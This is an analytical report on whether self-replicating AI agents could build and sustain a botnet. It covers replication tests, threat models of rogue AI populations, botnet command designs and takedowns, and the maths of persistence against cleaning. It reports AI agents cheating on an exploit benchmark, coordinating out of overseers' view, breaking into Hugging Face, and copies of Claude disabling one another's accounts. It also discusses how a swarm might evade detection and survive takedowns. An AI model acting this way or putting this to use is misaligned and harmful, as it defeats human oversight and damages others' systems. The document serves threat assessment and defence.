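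### The full sequence, under easy conditions

The experiment closest to real replication used eight virtual machines, rented from Google's cloud service, that imitated Android devices. An agent started on one and had to reach the others, transfer files and set up inference on each. According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models were able to ask a larger one for help but could not make good use of it.

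The test falls well short of demonstrating a self-copying worm, for two reasons. First, the researchers had left a debugging connection open on every machine, without a password, so the agent hardly had to break in. Some cheap TV boxes, including ones that Kimwolf infected, leave the factory in that state, but most devices don't. Second, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It was far too large for the imitation TV boxes, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, on the targets. Llama lacked GLM-5.2's ability to spread to new machines, so switching off GLM-5.2's server would have stopped the spread.

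Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s and co-wrote *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, expects self-replicating models to arrive. But he told Engadget that the method of entry in Anthropic's test was trivial and that "self-replicating" is somewhat of a misnomer. A classic worm puts a complete copy of itself on each machine, whereas each TV box in Anthropic's test held a fraction of a model. Bailey thinks a real AI botnet would more likely resemble a dropper, a small program that gets onto a machine and then installs other code. Most machines would hold only a small coordinating tool and take instructions from elsewhere in the network.

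Whether that counts as replication depends on the definition, but Bailey's version affects the cost of inference. The botnet could include millions of cheap devices with little memory while a few hundred better machines ran the model. It would be faster than anything in Anthropic's TV-box experiment, but it would depend on those few hundred machines.

Bailey also disputes how new the threat is. Mirai already ran on devices with many different chips, although people had to prepare a version for each type of chip. AI could automate that work and so change "the economics between attackers and defenders", but he didn't find Anthropic's demonstration of it compelling. He adds that some worms change their own code and behaviour, and an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do the same. This point seems his weakest, since Guan and colleagues' worm altered its own code and started using newly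 published flaws without any retraining, and Qwen3.5-9B improved by reading notes.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

None of the models in the study that can manage the whole sequence fit on the devices. Zhou and Freeman expect models with 30 billion parameters or fewer to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and say that small weight-based replicators may be possible soon after. Their forecast uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score for each model. In effect, they treat GLM-5.2's score as the level a model needs and extend the trend for small models until it reaches that level.

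The method is reasonable for a rough date, but it has weaknesses. The index measures general ability, and a small model might match GLM-5.2 on average but still be worse at long tasks where one mistake spoils the rest. The fact that one open-weight model passed is also weak evidence of where the threshold lies. Canal told Engadget he would have put the date at around summer 2027, but said Anthropic's staff may know more than he does about coming models. Both dates fall within a year of Amodei's warning.

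No test published since October appears to show a model of this size completing Anthropic's sequence alone. Even if one does so before the new year, that will fulfil the forecast only for a simplified test. The model would still produce a fraction of a token per second on a group of TV boxes and have to find devices it could enter.

### Replication on better hardware

An earlier study suggests that small models may already be capable enough to hack and self-replicate when they have adequate hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, 2026) reported tests from May 2026 in which an agent had to find and use a flaw in a web application, extract login details, and start a working copy of a model on the machine it had entered, along with the software and instructions that made it an agent. The tests covered four common types of flaw. Qwen3.6-27B, an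 open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts while running on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, more than four times as large, succeeded in only 6 to 19 per cent.

Among commercial models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. Both installed Qwen models rather than copies of themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of these models on their own servers. As in the GLM-5.2 experiment, the installed models were less capable than the ones that installed them.

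Palisade also found that a successful copy could attack another machine and produce a further copy. An agent must be highly reliable to complete a long chain of these steps unless it can retry the ones that fail. With one attempt at each step, an agent that succeeds 81 per cent of the time has about a 35 per cent chance of completing five steps in a row, while one that succeeds 33 per cent of the time has about a 0.4 per cent chance. Repeated attempts greatly improve both figures, but they require more inference and create more opportunities for someone to notice.

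The 27-billion-parameter result conflicts less than it seems to with Anthropic's finding that models below 30 billion parameters cannot reliably finish the process, because the model succeeded only one time in three and Palisade's machines were far more suitable than TV boxes. According to the website Live in the Future, every target ran a vulnerable application and had graphics processors able to run a model, and the researchers told the agents to replicate and approved their commands automatically. On the real internet, an agent would first have to find such machines. Small models were therefore limited in May partly by a shortage of suitable machines within reach, and improving the models alone will not remove that shortage.

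Even so, the change since 2025 is considerable. RepliBench, the UK test suite, originally tested five leading models on 86 tasks. UK AISI concluded at the time that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many components of it and were improving quickly. It found that they did consistently well at obtaining computing power, for example through a cloud provider's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and stay there. About a year later, Palisade's agents did copy themselves onto new machines, which had been chosen to make this possible. None of these tests measured whether a copy could stay for weeks on a machine whose owner wanted it gone.

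### The argument that nothing decisive stands in the way

Before any of these experiments, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, considered whether rogue agents could build up a large population. Its November 2024 report, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, found no decisive barrier. METR reasoned that agents could earn money through fraud, and that 5 per cent of the market for one kind of email scam would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could spend the money on chips, either through front companies or by buying ordinary gaming hardware. They could divide their computers among many hidden sites to survive a police search, and the experts METR consulted thought competent agents could keep most of those sites hidden. METR was less sure that such agents would be an important danger.

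METR's argument describes a different kind of swarm from Amodei's. Its agents own or rent most of their hardware, as a criminal business would, so they don't need a million TV boxes. Anthropic's measurements support this approach, since 40 chips bought with stolen money would match the inference capacity of a botnet the size of Kimwolf and be far easier to run.

Evidence since 2024 has strengthened some parts of the argument more than others. Agents have become much better at breaking into machines and setting up models on them. The incidents at Anthropic showed that agents can also go unnoticed for a while, but those agents ran on Anthropic's own computers for less than two days and had no costs to cover. METR's claims about earning a steady income and hiding computers for months remain mostly untested. Even if no single barrier is decisive, the chance of getting past all of them could still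 be low.

### Captured data-centre chips, and who would notice

A swarm would get free inference fastest by capturing machines that already have powerful chips. Zhou and Freeman call data-centre graphics processors a clear, high-value target. A typical server holds eight, and by Anthropic's comparison eight H100s can do the work of 400,000 TV boxes. Each H100 has 80 GB of memory, so two or three such servers could hold GLM-5.2, the model that completed nearly all of Anthropic's simplified test. Copies running on those servers could be as capable as the original.

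That would remove most of the limits that kept the TV-box worm slow. A swarm with a few dozen such servers could direct a large conventional botnet and attack company networks at the speed of a commercial service. But the Korea Times reports that Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, and TechRadar describes the threat as coming from advanced replicators that can breach hardened defences. The results from Zero Energy make such a break-in more believable, but a swarm would have to run the models that succeeded there through OpenAI's service or rely on a weaker open-weight model.

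A good graphics card in a home PC can hold a compressed 26-billion-parameter model by itself, and at an assumed 50 tokens per second it would replace about 1,900 TV boxes. TechRadar adds that newer security cameras and video-conferencing equipment contain chips designed to run small AI models. These machines are more useful to a swarm than TV boxes and easier to enter than a data centre. But PCs get regular updates, and gamers quickly notice when the fan gets loud and a game slows down.

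The owners of data-centre chips have even stronger reasons to look for unauthorised use. An eight-chip server costs several hundred thousand dollars, and its owner usually has paying customers or researchers waiting to use it. Any calculation a swarm runs there delays other work or appears on someone's bill. Data centres also record which account started each job, and their staff can disconnect a server within minutes of deciding to.

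*Let It Flow*, a paper by researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reports that in 2025 an agent in training used some of their graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to. The first warning came from the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service, which flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers at first took it for an ordinary security incident. OpenAI was slower in July 2026, when it noticed what its agents were doing only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

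Both companies had specialists on hand and full control of the hardware. A university department with two servers and a part-time administrator might take weeks to find an intruder, or might assume its own students were slowing the machines. Poorly monitored sites like this would be a swarm's best targets, but they hold only a small share of the world's AI chips. To expand much further, the swarm would have to use the large cloud companies' data centres, where the loss of a few hundred chips would soon show up in the accounts.

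## How would the machines stay coordinated as parts of the network are removed?

Defenders usually target a large botnet's command and control before cleaning individual infected machines. How much of the botnet this disables depends on how commands reach them.

### Central and peer-to-peer command

In a central design, every bot contacts a server that the operator controls to collect orders and report back. The operator can reach all the bots within minutes and see which ones answer. But the bots have to know where the server is, so an investigator who examines one of them can find out too. Police can then seize the server, or have its domain name redirected to a computer they control, called a sinkhole. The bots then contact the sinkhole, and investigators can count them. Operators usually hide the main server behind relays and give the bots several addresses to try, so a takedown works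 only if defenders close all of these routes at about the same time.

In a peer-to-peer design, each bot keeps a list of other bots and passes orders along. Suppose each list has 50 entries and defenders remove 90 per cent of the network at random. The chance that a surviving bot has lost all 50 contacts is 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about 0.5 per cent, so nearly all the survivors can still reach another bot. If defenders remove 99 per cent, about 60 per cent of the survivors are cut off. The drawback of this resilient design is that orders spread slowly. If every bot that has an order passes it to one more bot every half hour, the order takes 20 rounds, or ten hours, to reach a million machines.

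If a network accepts new bots, investigators can join it by running a fake one. They can then ask neighbouring bots for their lists of other bots and gradually map the network. They can also fill those lists with the addresses of their own machines until the real bots lose touch with one another. Most home devices are behind routers, so the network relies on the minority of bots that outside machines can contact directly, and defenders can concentrate on those.

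In both designs, bots that make contact more often are easier to detect. A bot that checks for orders every five seconds makes 17,280 contacts a day, a regular pattern that network monitoring can pick out. A bot that checks once a day is harder to notice, but an order takes 12 hours on average to reach it, and it is slow to learn of a new server if police seize the old one. Backup addresses help bots find their operator again, but they give investigators more places to look.

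### Three takedowns

GameOver Zeus, which appeared in 2011, combined the two designs. It stole banking passwords from Windows PCs. The US Justice Department estimated that it had infected between 500,000 and a million computers and cost victims more than $100 million. The bots formed a peer-to-peer network, in which some relayed stolen data to a few servers. A bot that lost its connection to the other bots could look for the operators at 1,000 domain names, which its software generated anew every week.

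Private researchers tried to take over the network in January 2013. *Wired* later reported that they had diverted 99 per cent of the bots to their own sinkhole but overlooked a small group that still communicated with the command servers. In the second week the operators sent a software update and regained control of the whole botnet.

The successful attempt, Operation Tovar, began on 30 May 2014 and involved police from more than ten countries and several security companies. Ukrainian police had seized and copied command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk earlier that month. The defenders then cut the bots off from one another and, under US court orders, redirected or blocked the fallback domain names. They also seized servers used for CryptoLocker, ransomware that the botnet distributed.

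In July the Justice Department reported that all or nearly all the active bots were communicating only with a substitute server set up for the operation. The number of infected computers had fallen by only 31 per cent. On 10 July, less than six weeks after the operation began, the security company Malcovery found criminals sending out a new version of the malware without the peer-to-peer network. They had to start again with new victims, and the new botnet never came close to the size of the old one. US prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running GameOver Zeus, but had not caught him a decade later.

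Emotet, which began in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details, had a more centralized design. Its bots contacted relays, many of them other people's hacked servers, which connected them to a few main servers. Its operators later sold other criminals access to the infected PCs. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and mid-January 2021. On 27 January 2021, authorities in eight countries announced that they had taken control of the whole system, which Europol, the EU's police agency, put at several hundred servers. The police also used the servers to send the bots an update that later removed Emotet.

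The takedown left almost nothing of the old Emotet network to reactivate, but the program's code and at least some of the people behind it remained. On 14 November 2021, nearly ten months later, researchers saw another botnet, TrickBot, installing a new version of Emotet on machines it already controlled. By March 2022 the telecoms company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines, about 8 per cent of the earlier total, although its count covered a shorter period.

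Operation Endgame, a series of international police actions that began in May 2024, tried to prevent this kind of rescue by attacking several botnets at once. In the first wave, police shut down or disrupted more than 100 servers and took control of over 2,000 domain names. Bumblebee, one of the targets, was active again by October. The second wave, in May 2025, took down about 300 servers and 650 domain names. Its targets included DanaBot, which US prosecutors said had infected more than 300,000 computers and caused at least $50 million in damage. US investigators seized DanaBot's command servers and charged 16 people, but most of the suspects remained at large. In November 2025, the security company Zscaler found a new version of DanaBot running on new servers.

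The need to keep in contact with bots had also exposed DanaBot. For nearly three years, a programming mistake caused its servers to include scraps of their memory in replies to bots. Zscaler's researchers could read those replies, which contained information about the operators and their servers.

Renting and setting up a new server takes a skilled criminal a few hours or days, so it probably accounts for little of the time these groups were away. The operators had also lost their bots and the income from them, and some had reason to fear arrest. AI would have to help with those losses to make takedowns much less effective.

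### A new server in six minutes

*Six Minutes to Compromise*, published in July 2026 by TrendAI, the research arm of the security company Trend Micro, is often cited as evidence that AI has changed this. TrendAI obtained 200 records of a Russian-speaking criminal's sessions with Gemini CLI, Google's AI agent for programmers, from March and April 2026. He used the agent to run a botnet of eight computers in a dental clinic. He typed requests in Russian, such as asking which machines were online, and the AI turned them into commands. Over the month he wrote 11 per cent of the text and the AI wrote the rest.

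On 23 March he told the AI to study a written guide to moving the botnet's command server. Six minutes later it had a new server running and had fixed several errors on the way. But when he came back from a break an hour and a half later, no bots had connected. The AI worked out that the old server was still receiving some of the traffic and told him to switch it off. All the bots were back 2 hours and 40 minutes after he started.

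This was a planned move. The old server still worked, and the criminal evidently still controlled the address that the bots contacted, since traffic was reaching both servers. In a takedown, police would try to seize both the server and the address. A new server is of little use to an operator whose bots are all connecting to a sinkhole, as GameOver Zeus's operators found. TrendAI, whose parent company sells protection against such attacks, says that takedowns still work but will lose some of their impact as rebuilding becomes quicker. That is plausible for small operators, who can now recover without hiring an expert. The instructions for running the whole operation fit into three text files totalling about 5 kilobytes, which anyone could copy.

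The criminal also depended on Google's model. When he asked it for a program that would spread by itself and infect as many machines as possible, it refused, and he gave up.

Joe Security's *ToxNetV2*, published in August 2026, describes a peer-to-peer Linux botnet of the same name, in which the AI's role is built into the malware. Any copy of the program can act as an ordinary bot or as the controller, but only the controller uses AI. It sends information about the botnet to GLM-5.2, which runs on an Nvidia service, and turns the replies into a list of proposed actions. Apart from some minor ones, such as keeping logs, these actions wait until the human operator approves the list.

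ToxNetV2's bots pass orders to each other over a peer-to-peer network, but they depend on a central AI, reached through an Nvidia account, to come up with those orders. If Nvidia closed the account, the bots could still pass on orders, but a person would have to think of them. Joe Security, which sells tools for analysing malicious software, studied the program's code. The code shows what ToxNetV2 can do, but not how many machines it has captured or whether the AI's advice is any good.

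### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

People gave the orders in both of those botnets, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 organised themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how they did this from the records of about 1,300 agents and a copy of their messages. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, helped with the investigation.

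OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some found that they could create folders in a shared internal store of software packages, and that other agents could read the folders' names. OpenAI reports that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model has solved.

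Late on 8 July, one agent used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon divided the work. One with a large allowance of computing time took over the notes of an earlier agent that had been given the same task, and began assigning work to others. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents set up mailboxes and rules about who owned a job and who could veto it. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. On 11 July, after an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack. About 700 agents took part in all.

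The agents probably joined the swarm mainly because they had the same problem, not out of devotion. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted to learn about or get access to the program that would score their work, while only 21 mentioned helping others. Nobody checked these classifications in detail. Some evidence supports Amodei's description of the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective". Many agents wrote about helping their peers, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the swarm.

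The agents were also mistaken about that problem. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the answers to their tasks. But a research paper had led them to believe that the scoring program would inspect their records and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have just submitted the answers. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the nonexistent check, and attacked another company to find information about it. The message board let the agents combine their skills, but it also spread this false belief, and none of them corrected it.

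### What happened when agents or channels disappeared

For most of this time nobody was trying to break up the swarm, but parts of it did disappear. On 6 July, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI replaced the package store after an outage, and the replacement wiped an earlier message board. The first agents that METR studied started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and some were exchanging messages by 17:00 the next day. No earlier channel had survived, so they invented a new one. OpenAI says its main model in the incident had been trained while earlier boards existed, which may have taught it the habit of exchanging messages.

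At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents suddenly stopped, including all 11 that METR had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR could not establish why. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. The loss of the coordinators may have caused some of the decline, but so many other agents stopped at the same moment that its effect cannot be isolated.

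Later agents could use what earlier agents had learned, even after the earlier ones had stopped running. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access to it. OpenAI's staff did not disable the 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages until 20 July.

A botnet could not count on the favourable conditions these agents had. They ran on OpenAI's computers with the safeguards against hacking switched off, and they all had access to the same store, which was in effect a central server that its owner could close. They controlled the 41 servers they had captured at Hugging Face by relaying orders through Hugging Face's own public site, which Hugging Face could also close. METR relied heavily on AI to read the agents' enormous records and warns that this may have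 exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

### When copies of one model work against each other

The agents in July had compatible aims. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of agents with incompatible aims. The researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each version of Claude.

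All the versions soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work, and disguised their own code as a rival's. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one copy locking out the others or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had won by force. In several runs, the copies held a contest to decide which language to use, and the losers gave up the task their user had set.

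This test is only limited evidence against a swarm. The agents fought because people had given them contradictory instructions, which a single operator could avoid, and the newest model nearly always made peace. However, a scattered swarm could produce contradictory instructions by itself. If a takedown split it into two groups that couldn't communicate, each might change its plans, and they might then compete for the same machines.

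Anthropic also measured what agents gain by working together. It had 45 agents with a shared forum search 15 software projects for flaws, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned section alone. The cooperating Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 per flaw. The separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But the cooperating agents were free to search in easier places, and when Anthropic counted only the code that both groups had searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so cooperation seems to have helped mainly by widening the search.

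Searching for flaws is easy to divide among agents because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game together, older models completed a smaller share of their joint changes as the group grew from 10 to 80 agents. Newer models mostly avoided this by keeping to their own files.

### True orders and false ones

The operator of a conventional botnet can sign orders with a secret key, as software makers sign their updates. Defenders who join the network can then block or delay orders but cannot forge them. However, anyone who seizes the key can command the whole botnet.

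At first, the agents in July had no such protection, because anyone could post on their board under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Others then started signing their messages. METR counted 19 agents with published keys and 429 signed messages, a tiny share of the total. A signature proved only that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

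Signatures are also less useful to agents that make their own decisions, because these agents act on reports as well as orders. A signature can prove that a report came from a particular machine, but not that the report is true. If defenders captured one of the swarm's machines and its key, they could send the others false reports about which targets were open or which methods had failed.

In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes gave false information. As the false reports became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. The agents had no warning that a source might be false, and a botnet whose agents were prepared for infiltration might do better. But it would face people who chose their lies carefully, whereas the source in Anthropic's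 test gave false reports at a fixed rate.

Computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in 1982 that a group exchanging unsigned messages is guaranteed to reach agreement despite *f* members sending false messages only if it has at least 3*f* + 1 members. A group of 100 coordinators could therefore tolerate 33 such members, but not 34. Signed messages relax this limit if every message arrives within a known time, but that could not be guaranteed during a takedown. Defenders can also create fake bots far more easily than a swarm can capture real ones, so the swarm could not safely give every new bot a vote.

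### Agreement and shared knowledge

How much coordination matters depends on what the swarm is trying to do. Separate groups could keep capturing cameras without coordinating, as the operators of rival Mirai botnets did. To flood a target with traffic, the machines need to agree only on the target and the time. But an attacker who wants to hold a cloud company's management system while its staff fight back needs agents that act in the right order and don't undo one another's work. Even in July, when the agents had fast connections and no opponents inside the network, coordination sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found its files overwritten after it had asked everyone to leave them alone.

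Identical copies of a model can agree more easily because they tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their version of a project. Copies that had lost contact might likewise choose the same place to meet. But if the model is open-weight, defenders could run it themselves to predict that place. Copies also make the same mistakes at the same time. When Anthropic asked agents to share a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

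Short notes about what works are easy to send even over slow links, since sending a 10-kilobyte file to a million machines takes only 10 gigabytes in total. Deciding what to send and getting it through intact is harder. METR identified 5,855 files on the July message board and could decode 4,489 of them, or 77 per cent. Most of the failures were apparently due to damaged or incomplete transfers.

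Agents can also fail to use what the group already knows. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, and divided the information so that the facts known to all four pointed to the wrong one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

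A large swarm would struggle with the volume of its own messages. The July agents posted about 63,000 messages, not counting files, or roughly 50 each. At that rate, a million agents would post 50 million in less than a week, far more than any of them could read, especially on captured devices where the AI runs slowly. By the evening of 9 July, the list of entries on the board had already reached 14 megabytes, which is why one agent set up the first mailbox.

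The obvious solution is a hierarchy in which some agents summarise reports for others. If each coordinator can handle 100 agents, a million agents need 10,000 coordinators, another 100 above those, and one at the top. This has some of the weakness of central command, because removing the coordinators, about 1 per cent of the machines, would break the hierarchy. Any copy of the model could replace a lost coordinator, but it would need its predecessor's notes, and the other agents would have to agree on which replacement to follow.

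## Could the botnet keep its machines while owners clean, patch and rebuild them?

Even a perfectly coordinated botnet loses machines every day because owners restart cameras, replace old laptops and reinstall servers, often without knowing they were infected. The botnet lasts only if it captures machines at least as fast as it loses them.

### The balance between capture and loss

Let *I* be the number of machines the botnet holds, and *N* the number it is able to capture, including those it already holds. Let *b* be the number of new machines each bot captures per day while nearly all the targets are still free, and *g* the share of its bots that the botnet loses per day. The standard equation for an infection that can return after recovery gives the daily change in the botnet's size:

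d*I*/d*t* = *bI*(1 − *I*/*N*) − *gI*

The first term is the machines gained, and the second is the machines lost. The first term includes the factor 1 − *I*/*N*, the share of targets still free, so captures slow down as free targets run out. A small botnet has nearly all its targets still free, so it grows if *b* is larger than *g* and dies out if *b* is smaller. Growth stops when gains equal losses, at *N*(1 − *g*/*b*) machines.

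Suppose a botnet would double every 3 days if nobody cleaned anything. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, by 3 gives *b* = 0.231. If owners clean half of the bots every 5 days, the same calculation gives *g* = 0.139. The botnet then doubles every 7.5 days and levels off at 40 per cent of *N*, which is 4 million machines if there are 10 million targets. If owners clean half of the bots every 2 days, *g* rises to 0.347 and the botnet halves every 6 days until it is gone.

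As a rule of thumb, a botnet survives if, without any cleaning, it would double in less time than owners take to clean half of its machines.

### Fewer targets, and targets won back

Cleaning a machine leaves it open to the same attack. Patching removes it from *N*, and the effect depends on how the botnet finds its targets. Suppose patches protect half of the 10 million machines. If the bots already have the addresses of the unpatched machines, *b* stays the same and the botnet settles at 2 million machines instead of 4 million. If they search at random, as Mirai's bots did, half of the searches that used to succeed now fail. This cuts *b* to 0.116, below *g*, so the botnet dies out. In this example, patching 40 per cent of the targets is enough to stop a botnet that searches at random.

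An adaptive attacker can regain some machines by finding other ways in. Suppose owners patch 2 per cent of the open machines each day, while the attacker finds a new weakness in 1 per cent of the patched ones. The number of open machines settles at a third of the original 10 million. A botnet that knows its targets would hold about 1.3 million of them, and one that searches at random would die out. If the attacker reopens 4 per cent of the patched machines each day, two thirds of the 10 million stay open, and the botnet that searches at random survives with about 670,000.

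Human intruders have already fought to keep machines as owners tried to remove them. In May 2023 the security company Barracuda patched a flaw in its email-filtering appliances that intruders had been exploiting for months. Mandiant, another security company, linked the intruders to China and found that they responded by changing their malware and strengthening their hold on some victims. In June, Barracuda told affected customers to replace the appliances, whatever patches they had installed. Replacement worked, but somebody had to deliver a new machine to each customer. A botnet of agents could respond this way to many more owners at once.

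More secure products reduce *N* before an attack begins. Engadget reports that Anthropic cites a British law banning easily guessed default passwords on connected devices. Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech professor, told Engadget that "even misbehaving agents are going to have a hard time" against hardened devices. But a law on new products doesn't protect the cameras already in people's homes, so *N* would fall only as owners replaced them.

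### What a restart removes

Much malicious software for cheap devices runs only in memory, so restarting the device removes it. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) provides the best measurements, which cover Mirai infections in the laboratory and among customers of a medium-sized European internet provider.

Researchers infected seven devices with Mirai in a laboratory, including a printer, a router and a satellite TV receiver. Restarting the devices stopped Mirai on all seven. The researchers then reconnected them to the internet without fixing the weakness that had allowed the infection. On average, the router was infected again in less than two minutes, and the slowest of five others in 47 minutes. The seventh device, a camera, stayed clean for the full 48 hours of the test because it refused all logins for half an hour after a wrong password,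 and the constant attacks kept it locked.

Çetin and colleagues followed 97 of the provider's customers for five months after they had first dealt with an infection, and only five were infected again, even though restarting a vulnerable device should be almost useless. Some customers had disconnected the device or changed its password, and others had reset their router, which on some models closes the openings that let outsiders in. But reinfection was also rare among customers who had received no warning, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

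The result from people's homes suggests that most of the devices left both *N* and *I*, often without any deliberate repair. If the laboratory result were typical instead, cleaning would hardly reduce the number of bots, because Mirai would recapture each device within the hour.

### Notifying customers and quarantining them

The provider also took part in a randomised trial that assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to one of three groups. The first group got no notice for two weeks, and the second got an email. The provider put the third group in quarantine, where customers could reach only 41 approved websites and a page explaining how to deal with the infection. They could leave quarantine by filling in a form about what they had done to deal with it.

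The table includes three other groups that the researchers followed without random assignment. The values of *g* are calculated from the median infection times, assuming a constant rate of loss. The last column applies them to the example botnet, which would double every 3 days if no machines were cleaned.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time | *g* per day | Effect on the example botnet |
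|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours | 0.25 | Halves every 33 days |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours | 0.22 | Barely grows; levels off at 3% of *N* |
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours | 0.64 | Halves every 1.7 days |
| Quarantine with an older, more technical notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours | 0.62 | Halves every 1.8 days |
| Provider's cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours | 0.33 | Halves every 7 days |
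| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours | 0.08 | Doubles every 4.7 days; levels off at 64% of *N* |

Email made no measurable difference. The first two rows have opposite outcomes only because both are close to the point where gains equal losses. Quarantine more than doubled the speed of cleaning, and the difference from the group without notice was statistically significant, although the groups were small. It worked even though about a third of the quarantined customers had tried running antivirus software on a PC, which does not clean an infected camera. About 40 per cent said they had disconnected a device.

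Cleaning was slow on business lines. Çetin and colleagues suggest this is because companies leave equipment running all the time, so a restart seldom removes the infection by chance. The same botnet could therefore die out in homes and survive in small offices.

The constant rates in the table also overstate how well defenders do. If the customers who received no notice had kept cleaning at the rate their median suggests, only 3 per cent would still have been infected after 14 days, but 26 per cent were. Between the fifth day and the fourteenth, the share still infected fell from 40 to 26 per cent, which is equivalent to halving every two weeks. (Some of those devices may have been cleaned and captured again, because the researchers counted any device they saw again within the next three weeks as never clean.) A botnet quickly loses the devices that people switch off at night, so more and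 more of those left are devices that nobody touches.

Anthropic recommends quarantine as one defence against AI replicators, according to Engadget. But a provider can only quarantine customers it knows are infected. The daily reports this provider relied on contained about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers could see with a network telescope. Mirai was also easy to spot because it probed addresses at random. An AI replicator's slow spread could make it harder to detect, according to SC Media's summary of the October study. Quarantine is also unpopular. Some customers who ran small businesses from home lost income, a few threatened to leave, and the provider had to answer their calls. Çetin and colleagues doubt that many providers would accept these problems.

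### How fast an AI botnet would have to spread

When Mirai was doubling every 75 minutes, *b* was about 13 per day. At that rate, it could have held 98 per cent of the devices within its reach even if it had lost a quarter of its devices every day, as in the group that received no notice. This explains how Mirai could survive when individual infections lasted only days. In *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?*, van Eeten and Hernandez Ganan tracked similar infections for more than four years and still counted Mirai's relatives among the dominant families. The operators of its successor Aisuru also searched continuously for vulnerable devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *DDoS Botnet Aisuru Blankets US ISPs in Record DDoS* (2025).

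An AI that has to work out how to capture each machine spreads far more slowly. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that a replicator on household devices might have "a doubling time of days". If the doubling time is ten days before losses, the botnet would shrink in every group in the table, including the business customers. If it is two days, the botnet could hold 27 per cent of its targets in homes that receive no notice, but it would still die out under quarantine.

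The TV boxes in Anthropic's study would have particular trouble. Setting up the larger model would take them at least 71 hours, and half of the Mirai infections in the group that received no notice were gone after 66 hours. At that rate, a group of 15 boxes would lose almost four a day. Moving the data would be easy, because each box holds about 0.9 GB of the model, which another box could receive in 12 minutes over a 10-megabit-per-second connection. But the group would also need spare boxes and some way to continue its calculation after each loss.

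Mirai's losses may be a poor guide, though. Çetin and colleagues warned that the high cleaning rates they found would change once attackers made malware that survives a restart. A botnet can also grow very slowly if almost nobody removes it. *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* (Jacobs, 2025) reports Google's account of a botnet that grew from 74,000 Android TV devices in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2025. If the two figures are comparable, which they may not be, it doubled about every three or four months.

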